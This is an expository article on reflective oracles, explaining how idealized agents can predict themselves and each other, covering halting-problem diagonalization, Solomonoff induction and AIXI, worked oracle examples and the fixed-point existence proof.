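# Reflective oracles: how idealized agents can predict themselves and one another

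## Why can an ideal reasoner not simply predict another one?

A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about what computer programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published the idea in 2015. They wanted a mathematical model of ideal agents that can reason about other agents as capable as they are, something older models could not provide. The subject combines computability theory, the study of what programs can do in principle, with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

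The ideal agent of textbook decision theory is a perfect Bayesian reasoner. It may not know which of many possible worlds it lives in, but it assigns a probability to each, and for any given world it can deduce exactly what would follow from each action open to it. Real agents have too little time and memory to do this, but Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, accept the ideal as a first approximation, one that much of statistics and economics rests on. They worry that it fails even for agents with unlimited computing power as soon as a world contains two of them.

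### Programs, coins and oracles

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, is a finite program that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can. A run either halts and leaves an output or goes on forever. A probabilistic Turing machine can also use as many random bits as it needs, so it might output 1 with probability 1/2, output 0 with probability 1/4, and run forever with probability 1/4. Because it might never halt, the probabilities of its outputs can sum to less than 1, which causes considerable technical difficulty later.

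Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will halt. If such a program, H, existed, we could write another program, D, that applies H to D's own code and then does the opposite of what H outputs. D would loop forever if H outputs "halts" and stop if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalization: it refutes a supposed predictor by constructing something that uses the predictor's output and does the opposite.

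D needs a copy of its own source code. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can always have one. The standard construction, called quining, divides a program into instructions and data, where the data is the text of the instructions. The instructions write out the data twice, once in quotation marks as data and once plainly as instructions, which produces the text of the entire program. The same technique lets two programs each contain the other's code.

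An oracle is a black box that correctly answers a program's questions, even those that no program could answer on its own. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether any given ordinary program eventually halts. A probabilistic oracle machine, or "machine" for short, is a Turing machine that can flip coins and consult an oracle.

### Two programs play Matching Pennies

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues consider two deterministic programs playing this game, each with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the state of the universe when they start to deliberate, including the opponent's source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that this kind of access would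 be extreme among humans but is trivial among computer systems. For a perfect Bayesian reasoner, it is hardly an extra assumption, because such a reasoner knows everything about each world it considers, including the opponent's code.

A reasoner can try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, but this fails if the opponent does the same. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a choice. Simulation does work when the opponent's program halts without running anyone else's. The reply is then computable, as the discussion of games in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains.

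A better method of prediction would not remove the difficulty. Suppose the first player is going to play heads. The second player predicts this and plays tails to avoid matching. The first player predicts that and plays tails to match, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to a similar contradiction. A deterministic program must play one or the other, but neither choice is consistent with both players predicting correctly and then making their best reply.

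The economist Ken Binmore recognized this problem in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He imagined a game that opens with the players exchanging their Gödel numbers, which are numerical encodings of their programs. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program from its code, could then predict how the opposing machines will behave. But in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore says it cannot both predict them perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is in this sense an unattainable ideal.

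Restricting the games and opponents partly avoids this problem. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) also assumed that each player's algorithm is common knowledge, and showed that players can act rationally if they keep to a natural subset of solvable games and to opponents who use rational algorithms. Other domains of games and opponents work too, but each requires its own solution algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. The result doesn't help an agent that can't choose which games and opponents it faces.

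The limits on outguessing an opponent imply Turing's theorem that no program can solve the halting problem. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) proves this from the fact that, for certain winnable games, no algorithm can win against every sufficiently well-informed opponent. A program that solved the halting problem would make such an algorithm possible, so no such program can exist.

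Game theory avoids the need to predict anyone's action by letting players choose mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in definite actions, since one player or the other always wants to switch, but it has one in mixed strategies, where both players flip a fair coin. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

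Fallenstein and colleagues object to the special status of players in game theory. A theorist describing a game has to list its players explicitly, but in the real world players are physical objects, no more fundamental than rocks or clouds, and an agent meets them as part of its surroundings. Giving each program a coin is also not enough. A programmer could write a program that flips a fair coin in Matching Pennies, but a general reasoner has to work out for itself that it should do so. For that it needs the other player's probabilities, which depend on its own, so the regress starts over with probabilities in place of actions.

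### Why a halting oracle does not help

Some questions about programs are uncomputable, so one possible remedy is to give the players a device that answers them. Suppose the first player has a halting oracle and the second is an ordinary program. The first player can ask the oracle about a test program that runs the opponent's code, halts if the result is heads, and loops forever otherwise. The first player learns from the answer whether the opponent will play heads, without risking an endless simulation.

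But the two players are supposed to be equals. If the second player also has the halting oracle, it is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle covers only ordinary programs. A stronger oracle could cover machines that use the halting oracle, but not machines that use the stronger one, and so on without end. These levels form the arithmetical hierarchy, which Leike and Hutter (2015) use in *On the Computability of AIXI* to measure how far various ideal agents are from being computable.

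An oracle with fixed answers cannot correctly predict every machine that consults it. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine itself will output "heads" or "tails" and then outputs the other one. Whichever answer the oracle gives is false. The usual remedy is a hierarchy in which an oracle takes questions only about worlds that contain no oracles, or strictly weaker ones. This restores consistency but excludes every world in which the agent has an equal.

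### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The same exclusion affects the two best-known definitions of ideal learning. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a method for predicting a sequence of bits. Its hypotheses are all the programs that might be generating the sequence, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight. The predictor mixes them:

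ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν runs over the hypotheses, w(ν) is the weight of ν, and ν(x) is the probability under ν that the sequence begins with the string x. The forecast that the next bit will be 1 is ξ(x1) divided by ξ(x). No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is always at least w(ν) · ν(x). The probability that ν gives to a string is therefore never more than 1/w(ν) times the probability that the mixture gives to it. This property, called dominance, is why the method learns. If a computable source generates the data, the forecasts converge quickly to the right ones. Leike and Hutter cite a bound of E + O(√E) on the total number of errors, where E is the number that a predictor who knew the source would make.

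Some of the programs in the mixture never produce a next bit, and no program can filter them all out. Solomonoff induction therefore needs something like a halting oracle, but its hypotheses are programs without one. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, describe a source that consults the predictor at each step and emits whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. If some program could generate that sequence, the predictor would in time give each coming bit a probability close to 1. But it never gives the coming bit more than ½, so no program generates the sequence, and the source is not among the predictor's hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that anyone could do this to a real-world predictor.

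Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the standard class of hypotheses contains a best mixture, in the sense that a program can approach its probabilities ξ(x) from below. But the forecasts are ratios of these probabilities, which are harder to compute. In general they are only limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses converge to them without any signal of when they are close. Giving the hypotheses access to a deterministic oracle doesn't solve this problem, because a program using that oracle can't compute the best forecasts over the enlarged class. A program with a stronger oracle can compute them, but if the hypotheses may use the stronger oracle too, it can't compute the new best forecasts.

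Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the approach from predicting to acting. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are environments, programs that turn the agent's actions so far into probabilities for the next percept, and it weights and mixes them as Solomonoff does. To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead through possible futures, averaging over percepts and assuming it will make the best choice at each later move. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is even further from computable than Solomonoff's forecasts. Leike and Hutter prove that its standard form is not limit-computable.

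An agent like that cannot be part of any environment it considers. For example, MIRI noted in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), which announced its work, that AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI. This matters because Bayesian agents typically do well only when the true environment is among their hypotheses, and two AIXIs that met would be in an environment neither had considered. Fallenstein regards this as a problem with perfect Bayesian reasoners in general, which have to know everything that happens in each possible world while living inside one of them.

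### Where the idea came from

The solution grew out of a problem in logic. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that an expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, because it could then formulate the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". At a MIRI workshop, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole". A language can contain a function P for its own subjective probabilities, and P can be almost entirely accurate about itself. If P gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between a and b.

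*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Assigning it 29% makes it true, but assigning it 30% makes it false. On Christiano's approach, the reasoner assigns it almost exactly 30% and is sure that this number is within any given margin of 30%, however small, but is unsure whether it is slightly above or slightly below. A fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable mapping sends some point to itself, shows that a consistent assignment like this exists, but not how to compute one.

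Christiano discussed a version with oracles with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, but it then stayed in his email. In November 2014 Fallenstein posted *Topological truth predicates*, a set-theoretic construction that drew on Christiano's reflection principle and on the mixed strategies of game theory. It relied on the same kind of fixed-point theorem that is usually used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Christiano commented that computer scientists might find the oracle version easier to follow. Fallenstein took up the suggestion and developed the oracle version further in *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015). Two papers followed that year, one on games and one on Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

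A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a machine's output probability is above or below a given threshold, where the machine can use the same oracle. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. An agent with access to a reflective oracle can therefore consider hypotheses about worlds that contain itself, its copies and equally powerful agents.

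## What exactly does a reflective oracle answer?

A query to a reflective oracle is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks whether M, running with this same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective if its answers meet two conditions for every query:

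- If P(M = 1) > p, the oracle answers 1.
- If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

P(M = 1) is the probability that M outputs 1, counting both M's own coin flips and any randomness in the answers M gets from the oracle. When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random between them, with any bias.

If M is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, then P(M = 0) is 1 − P(M = 1), so the second condition requires the answer 0 whenever P(M = 1) is less than p. The oracle's answer is then unconstrained only when P(M = 1) equals p.

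Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they make the same query, but the probability of each answer stays the same. If the oracle answers 1 to a query with probability 0.3, that probability applies whenever any machine makes the query. A list of these probabilities, one for each query, describes an oracle completely. Because calls are independent, a machine can use the oracle to find another machine's probabilities, but not to determine its random answers in advance.

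### Four small machines

Some very short programs show what the conditions require. Each program gets its own source code by quining and makes a query to the oracle about the program itself. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that query.

The first machine is a version of the liar paradox. It asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5 and then outputs the opposite of the answer:

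M = 1 − O(M, 0.5)

M outputs 1 when the oracle answers 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x. If this were more than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and M would never output 1. If it were less than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x = 0.5. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. Other queries about the liar get definite answers. The oracle answers 1 at p = 0.4 and 0 at p = 0.6.

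The second machine is the same except that its threshold is 0.7, so M = 1 − O(M, 0.7). The same argument gives 1 − x = 0.7, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3 and M outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle's bias has to be whatever puts the machine exactly on its threshold, so the solution is not always a fair coin.

The third machine repeats the oracle's answer instead of reversing it: M = O(M, 0.5). Now P(M = 1) = x. The oracle is correct if it always answers 1, because M then always outputs 1, and it is also correct if it always answers 0, because M then always outputs 0. x = 0.5 works too, because it puts P(M = 1) exactly on the threshold. No other value of x works. For example, if x were 0.8, P(M = 1) would be above 0.5, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

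The conditions allow x = 0, 0.5 or 1, so reflective oracles are not unique. Each value occurs in some complete reflective oracle, because Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to some queries in advance and still find an oracle that is reflective on all the others. A machine's behavior can therefore depend on which reflective oracle it uses, and two machines are guaranteed correct answers about each other only if they use the same oracle.

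The fourth machine makes the query (M, 0.5) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. The calls are independent, so P(M = 1) = (1 − x)². A probability above 0.5 would force x = 1 and one below 0.5 would force x = 0, and both lead to a contradiction as before. So (1 − x)² = 0.5, which gives x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. This is irrational, although the program contains only simple fractions. If the two calls always gave the same answer, the machine would be the ordinary liar and x would be 0.5.

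Suppose another machine, N, makes the fourth machine's query once and outputs the answer. N outputs 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2. Thresholds are rational, so none equals this probability, and the definition determines the oracle's answer to every query about N.

### Machines that may never halt

The conditions leave the oracle's answer open for more values of p when a machine might run forever. The machine in the earlier example outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. The first condition requires the answer 1 for every p below 0.5, and the second requires the answer 0 for every p above 0.75. Neither condition applies from 0.5 to 0.75. The width of this gap is the probability that the machine never halts.

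No oracle could satisfy the seemingly simpler rule that counts an endless run as a failure to output 1 and requires the answer 0 whenever P(M = 1) is less than p. One counterexample is a machine M that repeatedly makes the query (M, 0.5) about itself, tallies the answers, and halts with output 1 only if the tally becomes strong evidence that x is below 0.5. Statistical tests of this kind can run indefinitely with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

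If x is below 0.5, the machine is certain to halt eventually and output 1, so the oracle must always answer 1, which makes x equal to 1. If x is 0.5 or more, the machine outputs 1 at most 5% of the time, so under the simpler rule the oracle must always answer 0, which makes x equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory. Under the actual conditions, the oracle can always answer 1, because the machine never outputs 0 and so the second condition never applies.

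Fallenstein's first version of the oracle handled such machines by answering 0 about any machine that failed to halt under at least one possible oracle, as Taylor recounts in *Forum Digest* (2015). Its answers were therefore useful only for machines that halt no matter how the oracle behaves. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* replaced this rule by having the oracle treat every machine as if it produced an endless stream of bits. Where the real output stops, the oracle assigns arbitrary probabilities to the remaining bits. This version also swaps the meanings of the answers 0 and 1.

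Unlike a halting oracle, a reflective oracle may not reveal whether a program halts. For example, a machine might run another program and output 1 if that program halts. If the program halts, the oracle answers 1. If the program runs forever, so does the machine, and the oracle may still answer 1, so that answer doesn't show that the program halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle.

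The oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues construct in their existence proof has a single crossover probability q for each machine M, somewhere from P(M = 1) to 1 − P(M = 0). Even in the gap, the oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q, and it may randomize only at q. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the two ends of the range coincide and q is P(M = 1).

### Finding a probability without running the machine

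Each query returns only 1 or 0, but a series of queries can locate q by binary search. The first query compares q with 0.5, the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1. If the answer is 1, q is at least 0.5 and the search continues in the upper half, and if the answer is 0, q is at most 0.5 and the search continues in the lower half. Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries its width is 1/1024.

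Random answers don't stop the search from converging to q. The oracle randomizes only if the midpoint is exactly q, and then q is an endpoint of both halves. For the liar, the first query gets a random answer. If the answer is 1, the search moves to the upper half, gets the answer 0 at 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and converges to 0.5 from above. If the answer is 0, it converges to 0.5 from below.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, emphasizes that the search never runs M and only passes M's source code to the oracle. Machines that predict each other therefore avoid an endless regress of simulations. Each can find the other's probabilities to any chosen precision in a fixed number of steps.

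But no machine can find q exactly in every case. If one could, we could write a machine that computes its own q, outputs 1 if q is at most 0.5, and outputs 0 otherwise. Its q would then be 1 or 0, but a q of 1 would make it output 0, and a q of 0 would make it output 1. There is no contradiction if the machine instead estimates q by binary search. Whether the estimate is above or below 0.5 depends only on the first answer, so the machine behaves like the liar and outputs 1 half the time.

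### Completion

The crossover probability q also determines how to divide the probability that a machine M never halts between the outputs 1 and 0. The completion of M is the distribution that gives 1 probability q and 0 probability 1 − q. Each output is at least as likely under the completion as under M. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4, an oracle might have q = 0.6, so the completion would output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the completion is the same as M's own output distribution.

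In their talk on reflective Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues give a short procedure that turns any machine M into one that samples from its completion and halts with probability 1:

1. Set p to 0.5 and flip a fair coin.
2. On heads, put the query (M, p), output the answer, and halt.
3. On tails, put the query (M, p), move p to the middle of the half that the answer points to, and flip again.

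Suppose q is 0.6. The first flip comes up heads half the time, and the output is then 1, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Otherwise p moves to 0.75. The chance of reaching a second flip and getting heads is a quarter, and the output is then 0. Over all rounds, the probabilities of outputting 1 add up to exactly 0.6. The procedure needs two rounds on average.

The oracle's choice of q can be entirely arbitrary. Two programs with the same output probabilities can have different completions, and for a program that never halts on any input, every completion is allowed. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that any probability distribution over sequences, however far from computable, becomes computable with a suitable reflective oracle. No single oracle makes all distributions computable, because there are more distributions than programs.

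This arbitrariness is a drawback for anyone who wants to stay close to Solomonoff's method, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of learning for agents that are part of the world they predict. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a very short program that outputs nothing has no effect on the probability of any bit. After completion, the same program becomes a heavily weighted hypothesis whose predictions are whatever the oracle filled in, and these may have nothing to do with simplicity. The damage is limited because completion never lowers the probability of anything a program itself outputs, so a mixture of completed programs still dominates each of the original ones.

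*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a different oracle, which answers queries only about the forecasts of one particular Solomonoff-style mixture. With this oracle, runs that never halt add nothing to the mixture. However, each machine must set a limit on its oracle calls before it produces each bit, so agents using it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A reflective oracle imposes no such limit, and agents with different priors can use the same one at the same time.

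### One crossover point or a whole interval

The two conditions don't require a single crossover point, and Leike and colleagues left that requirement out of their 2016 definition. Their oracle may do anything in the gap from P(M = 1) to 1 − P(M = 0). For example, it could answer 0 at one threshold, answer 1 at a higher one, and flip a coin at a third. The two definitions agree for machines that always halt with output 0 or 1, because those machines have no gap.

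For other machines, a binary search under the looser definition can end at different points on different occasions. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completion as the average endpoint. Take the machine with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 again, and suppose the oracle flips a fair coin at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.75:

| Answer at 0.5 | Answer at 0.75 | Probability | Where the search ends |
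|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not asked | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.625 on average |

The probability of 1 in the completion is the overall average, about 0.594. Wyeth and colleagues show that a machine can still find this number reliably. They build a second machine that runs the random search and outputs 1 with probability equal to the endpoint. The second machine always halts, so it has a definite crossover probability, which equals the overall average. The first machine can find it with an ordinary binary search on the second.

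The looser definition slightly simplified the 2016 proof that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. But it covers only outputs of 0 and 1 and is hard to extend. Wyeth and colleagues returned to the definition with a single crossover point and called the oracles that satisfy it "step reflective oracles". Kusum uses the same convention.

### Longer outputs and larger alphabets

Predictors and agents have to deal with sequences of bits, not just single bits. Fallenstein's multibit oracle took queries about whether a machine's output begins with a given string. A few weeks later, *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* (2015) described a simpler method, in which the machine takes the earlier bits as input and outputs only the next one. The oracle gives the probability of each bit given those before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string. The probability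 of 101, for instance, is the probability that the first bit is 1, times the probability of 0 after 1, times the probability of 1 after 10.

Bits are enough in principle, since they can encode anything. But games are easier to describe if a machine can output an action such as "rock" as a single symbol, so Wyeth and colleagues extended the definition to any finite alphabet. A query is now about whether M outputs a particular symbol with probability greater than p. Each symbol has its own crossover probability, which is at least the probability that M outputs it, and these crossover probabilities must sum to 1.

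With two outputs, assigning probability q to 1 leaves 1 − q for 0. With three, the definition must explicitly require the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a machine outputs each of "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.4. Without this requirement, each crossover probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, so the total could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.8. With a total of 1, the oracle divides exactly the missing 0.4 among the three symbols.

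Machines also differ in what they should output. A player's machine should output actions, an environment's machine should output percepts, and different players may have different actions available. If there were one oracle for actions and another for percepts, each would have to answer queries correctly about machines that consult the other, not just about machines that consult only itself. This is because a player who wants to predict the environment needs the percept oracle, and an environment that contains other players needs the action oracle.

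Wyeth and colleagues instead use a single oracle and divide its alphabet into types. The crossover probabilities must sum to 1 within each type. The symbol named in a query determines the relevant type, and the oracle treats any output of another type as if the machine had not halted.

Suppose the actions are "left" and "right", the percepts are "light" and "dark", and a badly written machine outputs "left" with probability 0.5, outputs "light" with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. If we treat the machine as a player, it goes left with probability at least 0.5, and the oracle divides the remaining 0.5 between left and right. If we treat it as an environment, it produces light with probability at least 0.3, and the oracle divides the remaining 0.7 between light and dark. The same oracle can then answer a player's queries about its environment, its opponents and itself.

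## Why must such an oracle exist?

A definition can describe something that can't exist, as Turing showed for a program that decides halting. A reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many queries, and each answer must fit some machine's output probabilities, which depend on the oracle's answers to other queries. We can't settle the answers one at a time, because a later answer may make an earlier one wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore look for all the answers at once, as a fixed point, meaning a complete set of answers that is correct about the behavior it produces.

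### The liar as a fixed point

The liar, M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), reduces the problem to a single number. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the liar's query. The liar then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. We can check x against this behavior and correct it where necessary:

- If x is below 0.5, the liar outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected value is 1.
- If x is above 0.5, the liar outputs 1 less than half the time, so the corrected value is 0.
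- If x is exactly 0.5, any value from 0 to 1 is correct.

The graph of the corrected value against x is horizontal at height 1, drops vertically to 0 at x = 0.5, and stays at 0 from there. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, because the corrected value equals x there. They meet halfway down the drop, where x and the corrected value are both 0.5.

A deterministic oracle would have to use x = 0 or x = 1. Correcting either one gives the other, so no deterministic oracle can be reflective.

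Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point. An interval is a one-dimensional ball, but here the corrected value jumps from 1 to 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. Replacing the jump with a steep slope would make the function continuous, but the oracle would then give some wrong answers when a machine's probability is close to the threshold. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem allows a vertical drop because it applies to set-valued maps, which send each point to a set of points. A fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to the set it is sent to.

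### Correcting every machine by one step

For the general proof, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by a pair of functions. The first, query(M, p), is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The second, eval(M), is a proposed probability that M outputs 1. Both take values between 0 and 1.

The proof doesn't calculate eval(M) by running M with the answers in query, because a machine's true output probability can jump after a tiny change in the oracle. Suppose a machine W repeats one query until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability, however small, W is certain to output 1. If that probability is 0, W runs forever. Fallenstein's first version of the oracle avoided such jumps by excluding machines like W.

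The later proof avoids them by looking just one step ahead. It counts the contents of a machine's tapes as part of the machine, so that after one step M has become another machine, N or N′. The corrected value eval′(M) depends on what M does in that step:

| M's next step | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Computes without coins or queries, and becomes N | eval(N) |
| Flips a coin, and becomes N with probability r or N′ otherwise | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
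| Makes a query that gets the answer 1 with probability s, and becomes N on 1 or N′ on 0 | s · eval(N) + (1 − s) · eval(N′) |
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |

In the row for queries, s comes from the function query. As with the liar, the corrected answer query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The set-valued map sends each pair (query, eval) to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that these rules allow.

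At a fixed point, query and eval satisfy all the rules without any change. It remains to show that eval is then accurate enough about what the machines really do. Fallenstein and colleagues prove by induction that, for every number of steps T, eval(M) is

- at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and
- at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps.

For T = 0 this only requires eval(M) to lie between 0 and 1. Now suppose it holds for T. The probability that M outputs 1 within T + 1 steps is a weighted average of the probabilities that N and N′ do so within T steps. The rules make eval(M) the same weighted average of eval(N) and eval(N′), so the bound carries over. The argument for the output 0 is the same. As T grows without limit, we get

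P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

So eval(M) is the crossover probability of M, and the rules for query′ ensure that the oracle meets both conditions for being reflective.

For the machine W, the rules require eval(W) = s + (1 − s) · eval(W), which simplifies to s · (1 − eval(W)) = 0. If s is positive, eval(W) must be 1. If s is 0, W never halts and eval(W) can take any value, so the oracle can complete such a machine arbitrarily.

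### Why a fixed point exists

Kakutani's theorem covers spaces with finitely many dimensions, but here every query and every machine adds a dimension. Ky Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The extended theorem guarantees a fixed point if the set of candidates and the map meet certain conditions.

The set of candidates must be non-empty, convex and compact. Convex means that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate, which holds because averages of numbers between 0 and 1 stay between 0 and 1. Compact here means that every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges, number by number, to a candidate. This follows from Tychonoff's theorem that any product of compact spaces, such as closed intervals, is compact. Considering sequences is enough because the machines and queries are countable, so the space has a notion of distance, as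 Wyeth and colleagues verify.

The map must send every candidate to a non-empty, closed and convex set. Exactly one rule applies to each number in the new pair, and it either determines the number or allows any value from 0 to 1, so the set is never empty. The set is a box that in each dimension is either a single point or the whole interval, so it is closed and convex.

Finally, the map must have a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of candidates converges, and we choose one allowed correction for each so that the corrections converge too, then the limit of the corrections is an allowed correction of the limit candidate. The rules for eval′ use only sums and products, which preserve limits. For query′, suppose eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then it is also above p from some point in the sequence onward, so all the corrected answers from there on are 1 and their limit is 1, as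 required. The case below p is similar, and if eval(M) equals p in the limit, every answer is allowed.

Two of these conditions, the closed graph and convexity, explain why the oracle needs complete freedom when eval(M) equals the threshold p. The values of eval(M) can approach p from above, where the corrected answer is 1, or from below, where it is 0, so a closed graph requires both answers to be allowed at p. Convexity then requires every probability in between to be allowed too, which means the oracle may answer randomly.

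Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to larger alphabets by making eval(M) a probability distribution over symbols. A weighted average of distributions is a distribution, so the crossover probabilities at a fixed point sum to 1. If the alphabet has several types of symbol, each machine gets one distribution per type.

The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues note that the proof is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice, and in 2016 they replaced it with a constructive one. Before that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, it seemed that the oracle's completed probabilities might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

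### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any set R of queries and any choice of answer probabilities for the queries outside R, there is an oracle that keeps those probabilities and is reflective on R. Being reflective on R means that the oracle's answers to queries in R are correct about machines that use this same oracle. The ordinary existence theorem is the special case in which R contains every query.

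The proof changes only the rule for queries outside R, setting query′(M, p) to the fixed probability regardless of eval(M). This constant is a single point and doesn't change in the limit, so all the conditions of the fixed-point theorem still hold.

Fixed answers can be wrong. Suppose the oracle must always answer 1 to the liar's query at 0.5. The liar then always outputs 0, so the answer is false. If every other query is in R, the oracle answers those queries correctly given how the liar now behaves. At p = 0.4, for example, it answers 0, although a fully reflective oracle would answer 1.

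In other cases the fixed answers are correct. For the machine M = O(M, 0.5), we can fix any of the three solutions, x = 0, 0.5 or 1, and the oracle is then reflective on all queries. For any Nash equilibrium of a game, we can likewise find an oracle that makes agents play it.

Wyeth and colleagues describe a general way to use the theorem. They start with a set of machines that query the oracle only about machines in the set, and find answers that are correct for all of them. The theorem then extends these answers to every other machine. The original machines never query the oracle about the others, so the new answers can't change their behavior, and the complete oracle is reflective. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

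We can use this method to build a reflective oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. Take a machine that runs forever on every input, and set its crossover probability on input n to 1 if the nth program halts and to 0 if it doesn't. The definition allows these values because the machine never outputs anything. We can then find out whether the nth program halts with a single query at threshold 0.5. This doesn't contradict the result of Leike and colleagues that no machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle, because the method depends on a specially chosen one.

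### Building an oracle from a game

For some finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof, which turns the queries into a game. Let the set contain n queries, (M₁, p₁) to (Mₙ, pₙ). The machines in it must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. The set must also be closed, meaning that the machines make only queries in the set, and bounded, meaning that no run makes more than B queries. Both requirements must hold whatever the oracle answers.

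The game has n main players, one for each query. Main player i chooses 1 with probability xᵢ and 0 otherwise, and xᵢ will be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to query i. We want this player to choose 1 if P(Mᵢ = 1) is above pᵢ and 0 if it is below. The payoff for choosing 0 is therefore pᵢ, and the expected payoff for choosing 1 should be P(Mᵢ = 1).

But Mᵢ may query the oracle about itself, so the payoff for choosing 1 may depend on xᵢ. That calculation can't use the player's own action as the oracle's answer. If it did, then for the liar, choosing 1 would always yield 1 − 1 = 0 and choosing 0 would yield 0.5, so the player would always choose 0, which is the wrong solution. A machine may also make the same query several times, and each call needs an independent answer.

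Each main player therefore has B copies, who also choose 0 or 1. If all the copies choose 1 with the same probability as their main player, their actions can represent up to B independent answers to that query. Since a run makes at most B queries, P(Mᵢ = 1) is a polynomial in the x's, and payoffs that depend on the copies' actions can reproduce it term by term. For example, the machine that queries the oracle twice about itself outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x². If its main player chooses 1, that player's payoff is 1, minus 2 if the first copy chooses 1, plus 1 if both copies do.

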